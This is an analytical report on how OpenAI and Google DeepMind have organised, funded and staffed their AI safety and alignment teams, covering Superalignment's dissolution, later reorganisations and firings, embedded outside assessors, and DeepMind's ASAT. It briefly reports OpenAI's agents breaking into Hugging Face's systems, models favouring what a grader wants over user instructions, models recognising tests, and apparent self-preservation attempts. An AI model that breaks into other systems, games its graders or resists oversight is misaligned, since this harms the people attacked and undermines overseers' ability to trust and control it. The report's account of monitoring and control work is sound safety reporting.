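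Before Aschenbrenner was fired, a company lawyer asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the November crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter supporting Altman's return. OpenAI also alleged that he had not been forthcoming during the investigation and had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it didn't like.

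OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on these claims, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. As a fired employee, Aschenbrenner had reasons to tell the story favourably, and he conceded that he had been undiplomatic and probably annoying about security. But he turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars rather than sign a non-disclosure agreement, so he could speak more freely than most people who left. He soon published a widely read essay on the future of AI and later used its argument as a hedge fund's investment thesis, as Fortune (2025) reported.

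It remains unclear whether the firing was fair. But if the account of the lawyer's questions is accurate, the company had begun to doubt the loyalty of a team it had promised a fifth of its compute.

### The end of the team

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike posted "I resigned" immediately afterward. Other safety researchers had already left, including William Saunders earlier that year and Daniel Kokotajlo in April, according to Fortune (2024).

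Leike explained the decision three days later, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, Leike wrote, and had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. Leike had also long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, so a larger compute allocation might not have kept Leike at OpenAI. Leike ended the thread by urging the remaining staff to act with the gravity their work deserved.

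The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into the company's wider research (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI reassigned the remaining members. Leike joined Anthropic, and OpenAI later formed other teams to work on alignment.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and defending the company's record. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they said OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular and had helped pioneer the testing of AI systems for catastrophic risks. They promised "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and, according to Neowin, more safety research on different timescales.

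Kahn read the reply as a move towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on making future models safe. Learning from real models as they arrive is reasonable, since they may turn out quite different from what theorists expect, but Superalignment's work was already largely empirical. Its main result came from training models and measuring them, and its plan called for deliberate tests of misaligned ones. The team stood out because it worked on failures that would matter for later, more capable systems, and that work is the easiest to postpone when a product is due.

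Three reassigned researchers who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had also left OpenAI by late August, according to Fortune. Including the two leaders and the two researchers whom OpenAI fired, at least seven of the paper's twelve authors left within nine months of its publication.

### What the pledge left undefined

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, but one of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate that amount.

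Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units a year, for a total of 80 over the four years, or 5 units a year, for a total of 20. OpenAI could also have provided 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the rest of the 20 in the last. If the team received 2 units in its first year, it would have been on schedule under the third reading but would have had only a tenth of the amount due under the first.

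The words "to date" fix the amount at its July 2023 level, however much compute OpenAI acquires later. If its supply grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. Many people who heard "20% of compute" probably imagined a constant share of a growing supply, which would be far more compute.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman, and their first question was whether OpenAI would honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not just to one team. Altman repeated this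 in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

The original announcement partly supports this defence. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it did not literally promise the whole 20% to Sutskever and Leike. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse and bias. If all of its safety work counted towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target largely with work that it would have needed for its products anyway.

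The announcement also left enforcement of the pledge to the company's ordinary budget process. Executives who had to find compute for new products decided each quarter how much the team would get, and OpenAI named nobody who could check the total or overrule them. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company had made a public commitment because something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. The pledge could not protect the research from that pressure because it settled none of the allocation decisions in advance.

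The vagueness also hurt the people who joined. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had used the pledge to recruit many of them, and that people could reasonably debate how much compute the team should have, but not whether the company should keep a promise that had persuaded people to join. Researchers also need to know roughly how much compute they will have in six months before they can plan a large experiment. Although less impressive as a headline than 20%, a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter that Leike could spend without further approval would have been much more useful.

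On the loosest reading, OpenAI still has until July 2027 to provide the compute.

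## OpenAI's safety organisation since Superalignment

OpenAI did not replace the Superalignment team with a similar one. After May 2024 it moved the remaining alignment researchers into its research division, and over the next two years it closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, which did less alignment research than their names suggest. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under an executive who is also a vice president of research. By early October four more people who worked on safety had left, three of them because they were fired. In November OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work at the company and check some of its alignment work.

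### Two homes for alignment work

When OpenAI merged Superalignment into research, it made John Schulman, a co-founder who had led post-training, the scientific lead for alignment. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. The closest figure to a count of who remained is the former researcher's estimate, from the same month, that about 16 people were focused on AGI safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune at the time that the company was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

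A separate department, Safety Systems, was already doing alignment work on models close to release. Lilian Weng, who built the department, said it had more than 80 people when she announced her departure in November 2024. Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work covered model alignment, reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

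OpenAI now had alignment researchers in two groups under different managers. The split made some sense because one group could work on methods for later models while the other fixed the current one. But faults in a current model are often the best evidence of what will go wrong in later ones, and both groups' fixes have to go into the same training run.

In September 2024 the board also made its Safety and Security Committee, which had originally included Altman, an independent body led by Zico Kolter with the power to delay a launch. This gave safety staff a possible ally outside the management chain, although the committee's members are part-time directors who depend on staff to tell them what is wrong.

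### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness was a policy team that advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly powerful AI. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team was closing. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent than an employee can be.

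The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. There is no reliable public count of the people involved. OpenAI lost little or no capacity for technical alignment research in the closure, but it did lose a group whose job included telling the leadership that the company was not ready.

Some of Brundage's projects passed to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was then setting up. Writers mistake this team for a second Superalignment more often than any other. Miao (2026) says in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, that the team took over from Superalignment, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be the successor.

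Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment despite the similar name. When Altman gave Achiam the Mission Alignment job in September 2024, he described it as working across the company to get all the pieces, including the culture, right for OpenAI to succeed at its mission. OpenAI later called the team a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the effects of AI. Superalignment trained models and ran experiments on them, and it still had about 25 people after its leaders resigned. Mission Alignment had six members according to Miao, and six or seven according to press reports of its closure. That was too few to run Superalignment's research programme, which was not part of the team's remit.

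OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and sent the members to research and product teams. Achiam became the company's chief futurist, then resigned in July after nine years of safety research there.

OpenAI has shut down its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, but only Superalignment was a dedicated alignment team. Critics who list all three as alignment teams therefore overstate how much research the company gave up. The closures show a different problem more clearly, which is that each time OpenAI moved people who had time to think beyond the next release into groups with more immediate work. Some of them may have continued working on the same questions there, but outsiders can't check this by looking for a team's publications or asking who leads it.

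### The merger of July 2026

Heidecke told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. WIRED broke the news and described a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained a new structure. Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's safety teams would report to her, and she reports to Chen. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

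WIRED reported that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but that doesn't establish that he left because of it. Other senior staff left around the same time. Achiam had resigned days earlier. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Miao counts Heidecke as the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. The count includes policy staff as well as alignment researchers, so it is a better measure of turnover among senior safety staff than of turnover in alignment research.

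In the memo, Chen justified the merger by saying that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that the resulting shorter release cycles had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. If a lab releases a model every six months, a separate safety department can test the nearly finished model for several weeks and send back a list of faults. With a release every six weeks, the testers have barely started when the launch date arrives, and the researchers who could fix the faults have moved on to the next training run. The earlier role that Chen promised safety staff is meant to prevent this.

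The commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the new reporting line is more worrying than the number of departures. Safety staff now report to the people responsible for building the models. A safety leader who thinks a model needs another month has to persuade an executive whose division would be late as a result. That executive can also decide which projects safety researchers work on and how much compute they get, which matters more from day to day than arguments over launches.

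Chen's explanation gives this objection some support. In the memo, Chen treats the faster schedule as something safety has to adapt to, but OpenAI sets the schedule, and Chen runs the division that trains the models. An independent head of safety could have argued for less frequent releases. Merging the teams solves the coordination problem but makes it less likely that anyone senior will make that argument.

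However, Glaese came from alignment. Someone who has run alignment research knows what the work needs, and as a vice president may get more of it than Heidecke could from a neighbouring department. The old structure had also failed to protect Superalignment, even though the company's chief scientist was one of its leaders. But much depends on Glaese personally, which is a weakness because the next person in the post could come from capabilities research without any further reorganisation.

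Miao doubts that rearranging the teams can help much, citing a 2026 paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute that models a race to build AGI. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which helps prevent a catastrophe. If the industry's total resources are fixed, the share spent on speed grows with the number of competitors. Past a certain number, companies keep racing even if they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because they would rather win than let someone else win. If this is roughly right, a safety chief faces the same pressure from the chief executive whether the role is independent or merged. The model leaves out many things, including employees who refuse to go along, of whom OpenAI had many in 2026.

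One piece of evidence could count in the merger's favour. In August, a month after the change, OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run, which was the sort of early intervention Chen had promised. But that summer OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An incident like that might have led OpenAI to hold back the run under any reporting line.

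### Three firings and a resignation

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They were on its safety team and had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Axios).

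All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Curi presents the firings as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent has limits. Colleagues may have seen them that way, but the posts are separate from the alleged sharing, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI fired anyone for them. Whether the punishment was fair depends on what the researchers shared and what the outside organisation already had permission to see.

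The allegation closely resembles the one made in 2024 against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he had only asked outside researchers for feedback on a safety document. Alignment researchers have unusually strong reasons to talk to outsiders. Many of the people best able to check their work are at small nonprofits or other labs, and the field's norms come from academia, where circulating a draft is routine. A company worried about trade secrets and foreign spies will see this differently. OpenAI may or may not have clear rules about such sharing, but two sets of its safety researchers have now lost their jobs over what the company considered violations.

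The firings also came when researchers had more influence at OpenAI than their formal positions gave them. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though OpenAI says what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. Researchers have this influence because top machine learning scientists are very hard to replace and can leave for a competitor. It is a real check on the leadership, but it has no formal procedure behind it and depends on how much the company fears losing particular people.

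David Robinson's resignation became public two days after the firings. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and after three and a half years was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He resigned over how the company works. Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's coverage, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), notes that TechCrunch did not report any link to the firings.

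In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", because the company learns about many problems only when they happen, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. Robinson cited the break-in at Hugging Face as one example. Robinson wanted the labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, where operators cannot rely on learning from accidents, and argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

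OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That is probably true, but it doesn't quite answer Robinson, who was criticising the method of improving safeguards after each failure. A stronger defence would be that nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor core behaves when it loses coolant, while no comparable theory predicts what a new model will do with a set of tools. Some learning from use is therefore unavoidable, and the practical dispute is over how much testing should happen before a model is used.

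Robinson's complaint also bears on the July merger. Bringing safety staff into decisions earlier helps if they were arriving too late, but much less if everyone, including the safety staff, is rushing to meet the same launch date. Robinson was writing up the results of safety work rather than doing alignment research, but few people knew better what each launch had left unfinished.

### Outside assessors inside the company

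On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already made a similar pledge and that details of the Hugging Face attack had just alarmed the field. The first agreements followed on 16 November.

For years, labs had usually given outside testers a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage while only the lab's own staff are using it. Outsiders with access only to the model also cannot inspect company procedures that affect risk, such as whether monitors cover every use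 of the model. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

OpenAI chose four organisations for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden objective. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each a different subject. Much of the detail comes from the assessors' own announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

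| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access, with a second assessment of the monitors planned |
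| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site from early December, one public report |

The agreements do not deliver what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees tell assessors about things the assessors failed to ask about. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can request conversations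 with other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

"Employee-like access", much like "20% of the compute", was a striking but undefined phrase, and the company that had to provide the access supplied the details later.

The new terms are still a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts that required the company's written approval for an assessor's publications and made even the terms of the agreement confidential. Transluce can now report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that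 OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about it. Apollo gives the risks of such models as a main reason for having embedded assessors. Kolter's committee, which can delay a launch, will see the unredacted findings, but the public won't.

The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Six weeks is enough to review a set of evaluations, but it is much less useful for finding out how a company behaves when a launch is running late, because OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and agree to the dates in advance. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller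 assessment in early 2027.

The outside assessors add little labour. Apollo's six people working for four months provide two person-years of work, compared with about 67 over the same period from the roughly 200 safety staff Kolter described. Outside staff are worth having because their salaries and promotions do not depend on Chen or Glaese. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Goodfire works more like an internal team, because its findings are meant primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion.

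Earlier collaborations suggest what such outsiders can add. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few organisations outside the big labs could have run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method instead. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on testing training meant to prevent scheming, and on research showing that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over the user's instructions.

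In each case the outsiders checked or extended work that OpenAI's researchers had to do. If Transluce finds that an evaluation misses a kind of deception, someone at OpenAI still has to build a better one, work out why the model deceives, and add a fix to the next training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. Assessors can make it harder for OpenAI to ignore its alignment researchers, but only if it still employs enough of them to act on the assessors' findings.

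## Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team

Google DeepMind's main alignment team is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah. The lab has had an AGI safety team since 2016. In August 2024, ASAT had between 30 and 50 people, after nearly doubling in about 20 months. Its two long public updates in July 2026 did not include a newer figure. Between those dates, ASAT put more of its effort into getting safety measures into Gemini, while other Google teams took on much of the work it had started.

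### From two teams to one

In 2022 DeepMind split much of its technical work on AGI safety between two teams. The Alignment team ran many small projects and used abstract arguments to judge whether an approach could work on much more capable systems. This method was quick but gave less useful feedback than experiments. The Scalable Alignment team chose fewer projects and tried to make the most promising approaches work on the strongest models available. Its plan relied on AI systems criticising their own answers for human judges, so it recruited cognitive scientists as well as machine learning researchers.

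By August 2024 the two teams had become ASAT, made up of AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment worked on subjects such as interpretability and scalable oversight. Frontier Safety worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and tested models for those capabilities. Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led ASAT. Dragan also ran the larger organisation it belonged to, which included a group that did safety training for the Gemini models of the time and another that worked on aligning models with people who hold different values.

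Shah and a colleague, Seb Farquhar, described the team again in two posts in July 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, cover seven areas:

| Area | What the researchers do | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Monitor AI agents and keep models' written reasoning readable | Monitoring systems for agents that Google uses internally |
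| Deep Alignment | Find and fix sources of misalignment in Gemini | A study of which parts of post-training shape Gemini's safety |
| Language model interpretability | Use models' internal workings to solve practical problems | Detectors for misuse of Gemini |
| Amplified oversight (the team's name for scalable oversight) | Help weaker judges train stronger models, mostly through debate | A debate format that makes it harder to hide a flaw among many difficult sub-questions |
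| Alignment evaluations | Test whether models sabotage or scheme | Honeypots based on real situations from deployment |
| Frontier Safety | Assess severe risks and help develop safeguards | The risk report for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Causal alignment | Study what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals | A proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world |

These areas don't match the subteams exactly. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) also mentions building tools and AI assistance to speed up safety research. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside listing of the lab's safety teams, includes an ASAT engineering group for automated alignment research.

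Researchers have had a lot of freedom to choose their own projects. Shah wrote in February 2025 that team members could start a project if they found enough collaborators and convinced him that it would plausibly reduce risk. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities. Frontier Safety was somewhat more likely to assign people to tasks. By July 2026 the team was less able to arrange its work around the people it hired, because it had taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

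### How fast it grew

In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked for the team's size, the reply was that "anywhere between 30 and 50" people was defensible, depending on whom one counted. The range excluded people working on present-day safety or on resistance to adversarial attacks.

Growth rates of 39% and 37% together multiply the team's size by about 1.9 (1.39 × 1.37). Dividing the range of 30 to 50 people by 1.9 gives roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, so the net gain was about 14 to 24 people. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates use one arbitrary boundary for who counts as part of the team, while the size range allows for several. The team expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

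The July 2026 posts don't show whether the growth continued. Neither do the two outside estimates for 2025, 30 and more than 40, since both are consistent with the range the team gave a year earlier. Growth may have slowed, since Shah said in December 2025 that the team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. But those are high standards for comparison, and by July 2026 ASAT was recruiting in all its areas of work.

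Shah wrote in February 2025 that none of the team's projects was short of compute and that people were by far its scarcest resource. He estimated that a given percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same increase in compute, for increases below 25%. He warned that if a team grows much faster than that, hiring another person can make it less effective. ASAT had grown by more than 25% in each of the previous two years.

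This is almost the opposite of the Superalignment team's complaint at OpenAI. Shah was recruiting when he wrote it, so he had a reason to make the team's resources sound good. But he admitted one shortage while denying another, which makes the denial easier to believe.

### The turn to production

In 2024 a reader asked why ASAT didn't do more practical work, such as testing defences against attacks that were already possible. The reply was that most of the work needed to make current products safe had little relevance to misalignment, and that the team's research might progress about ten times more slowly if it did only that work. The team's existing balance was right, according to the reply, "at least while models are still not that capable".

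Models have since become much more capable. Shah and Farquhar call the present stage "the midgame" and say the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. This shift is clearest in Deep Alignment, a relatively new area whose researchers work closely with the Gemini teams. ASAT used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate priorities because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

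Shah and Farquhar now think progress on current models can carry over to the first systems that could greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. If AI advances very quickly, a near-future Gemini might be that first system. Choices made now could also persist in later models. For example, today's models tend to reason in readable language because they learned from human text, and developers could preserve that tendency or train it away.

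One Deep Alignment project found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, drives Gemini's safety properties. Another investigated why simple filters on those examples fail to improve safety. A third trained models on artificial documents meant to instil good traits, much as Anthropic did in its blackmail project.

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) fits awkwardly with this explanation. Farquhar and Shah say that much of the work on current AI systems won't carry over to the systems that pose significant risks, and that ASAT differs from other labs' safety teams by focusing on more capable future systems. The two posts are compatible if Deep Alignment picks only the minority of current problems whose solutions will last. The future systems they have in mind are typically AI of roughly human intelligence that dramatically accelerates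 progress, which is less remote than it might sound. Still, a team that expects most work on present models to become obsolete is likely to start such work late.

Farquhar and Shah admit that the team's focus on future systems has likely made it late to valuable opportunities with present ones, such as work inspired by the persona selection model. This is the idea that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects which one it plays as an assistant. The admission is fairly convincing because it appears in a recruitment post, where they could easily have left it out.

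The team's interpretability work also changed direction. In 2024 it focused on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature corresponds to something people can recognise. The team had designed new versions and released a large set of them for Gemma 2, a model anyone can download. But when the researchers tried to use them for practical tasks, the results were mostly negative, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere.

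ASAT now does more work with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, and has helped put some into production to catch misuse. The team also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model had a harmful aim. In one case, ambiguous instructions turned out to have caused apparent attempts at self-preservation. ASAT hasn't completely abandoned sparse autoencoders, and released a second set of them for outside researchers.

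Frontier Safety work has spread furthest beyond the original team. ASAT did much of it in 2024, but Shah and Farquhar say it now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". Google's security staff also help build monitoring systems for the agents the company uses internally. In December 2025 the security team was hiring engineers to work on AI control (preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned). A count of ASAT's staff would leave these engineers out, although Shah expected control to be the main argument for Gemini's safety against misalignment in the medium term.

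The size of the core team is therefore a poorer measure of Google's effort than it was in 2024. Counting everyone who contributes would instead overstate that effort, because an engineer on another team might spend only one day a month on Frontier Safety. The total hours spent on the work would be more informative, but even Google might find that hard to calculate.

### Why implementation is harder than research

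Shah told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but that implementing the ideas is harder. Google has to produce a single set of model weights for Gemini that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements. Gemini must be safe, follow instructions, respond quickly and speak many languages, for example. A change meant to improve one of these can damage another that seems unrelated. If a new dataset makes the model safer but worse at some other task, the developers may not be able to use it.

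Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. If people want a lab to adopt a change, Shah advises them to treat the company as apathetic, even though he thinks it does care. Like Nanda, he wants them to show that the change won't damage anything else.

Shah's explanation is plausible, but an outsider would struggle to tell a company that cares about safety and has too many constraints from one that doesn't care very much. Each safety change takes a lot of engineering work, but the number that fit into a model also depends partly on management. Google's researchers could probably fit in more if the company accepted a later launch or a slightly worse score on something else.

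If Shah is right about the bottleneck, hiring more researchers could just produce more proposals for the same few places in Gemini. That fits his preference for people who "want to do the obvious thing and land it" over those who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. He wrote in February 2025 that the team was short of people, but it particularly needs strong software engineers.

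Shah also rejects the idea of giving his team a veto over launches, which he thinks assumes that the team and the company are adversaries. If he believes something is wrong, he goes to Dragan, who by December 2025 was also co-leading Gemini's post-training. If she agrees, she can recommend against the launch, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them both. Dragan's second job gives safety staff an ally with influence over how Google trains Gemini, but it also makes her responsible for the product they might want to delay. Mia Glaese is in a similar position at OpenAI.

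Evidence may persuade colleagues more effectively than authority, though not always the evidence a safety team produces. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about what had changed their minds on safety. Shah recalls that, with one exception, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4.

Shah is equally sceptical of public promises. A few years ago, many safety researchers wanted labs to add more alignment papers to pretraining data so that models could help with the research. Now they would rather remove those papers, partly because the papers could teach a misaligned model to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include them would have to keep a bad policy or break its promise. Shah thinks companies can usually get out of such commitments anyway, and OpenAI's compute pledge supports this view. But his objection that research priorities change applies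 less well to a promise of resources, because researchers need compute whichever technique works best.

### How the team hires

The July 2026 advertisement lists three qualifications: a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development or machine learning, and experience working with research teams. Its priority areas are Deep Alignment, stress testing, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight.

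Farquhar and Shah encourage applicants to include a short note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want the job. They ask for blunt language and real reasons, and promise that a person will read it. The process then has four stages:

1. The team screens CVs and notes.
2. Applicants who pass have a short screening interview, designed so that weeks of practice won't help much. It has no standard coding puzzles.
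3. A fairly small number go on to about four remote interviews on a range of topics.
4. A very small number have a final set of interviews to match them with a subteam.

The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months, which is long for a team whose priorities can change within a year. Farquhar and Shah say they are trying to shorten it.

The team looks for people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity, although team members disagree about the details and the best plan. It also wants self-starters who can make decisions under uncertainty and who put the team's needs first. Requiring belief in the mission is sensible for a job whose results may be hard to measure, but it could make the team less likely to notice when its shared assumptions are wrong.

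Applicants may use coding agents without limit in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail. In 2022 DeepMind's rough test for a research engineer was whether the person could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. The interviews now test skills closer to the present job, which involves directing agents and noticing when their work is wrong. The change also means the team already assumes that each engineer's output depends heavily on AI, so comparing its headcount in 2024 and 2026 would miss part of any change in capacity.

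AI has also made hiring harder. Shah said in December 2025 that the team was less likely to hold open recruitment rounds because so many applications were AI-assisted. An earlier round had included a test to catch applications written by language models, which also caught perhaps 5% of the human applicants. The team still held another open round seven months after Shah's statement.

### Work outside the company

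ASAT also extends its capacity by advising researchers outside Google. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of this outside work in two years.

In February 2025 about ten team members were doing substantial outside mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 researchers who produced about 25 papers. That matches the highest estimate of ASAT's own size in 2024, but some of the researchers were in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, so the total isn't equivalent to the same number of full-time staff.

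Shah is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration when a project doesn't need the lab's models, its compute or eventual use in Gemini. The team can then focus on work that only a lab can do, while other people pursue ideas it would otherwise drop. For example, ASAT supervised outside researchers who built on its first investigations of suspicious model behaviour.

The arrangement adds research capacity, though Shah says that isn't the team's main shortage. Someone in a university or a mentoring programme can't change Gemini's post-training or repair the code that runs it. But the advising also trains people who may later take jobs where they can do such work. Farquhar and Shah say many of the team's alumni now work full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

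### New leadership and two departures

In August 2026, weeks after the July posts, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab, and Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu had championed its mission from the beginning.

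Farquhar and Shah told applicants that ASAT had significant support from the leadership. In December, Shah argued that the company cared about safety, citing as part of his evidence that Hassabis had founded DeepMind with this mission. Superalignment's experience after Sutskever lost influence shows how much one senior supporter can matter. ASAT may be less vulnerable to such a loss because many other Google teams now take part in Frontier Safety, but that also means it depends on people it doesn't manage.

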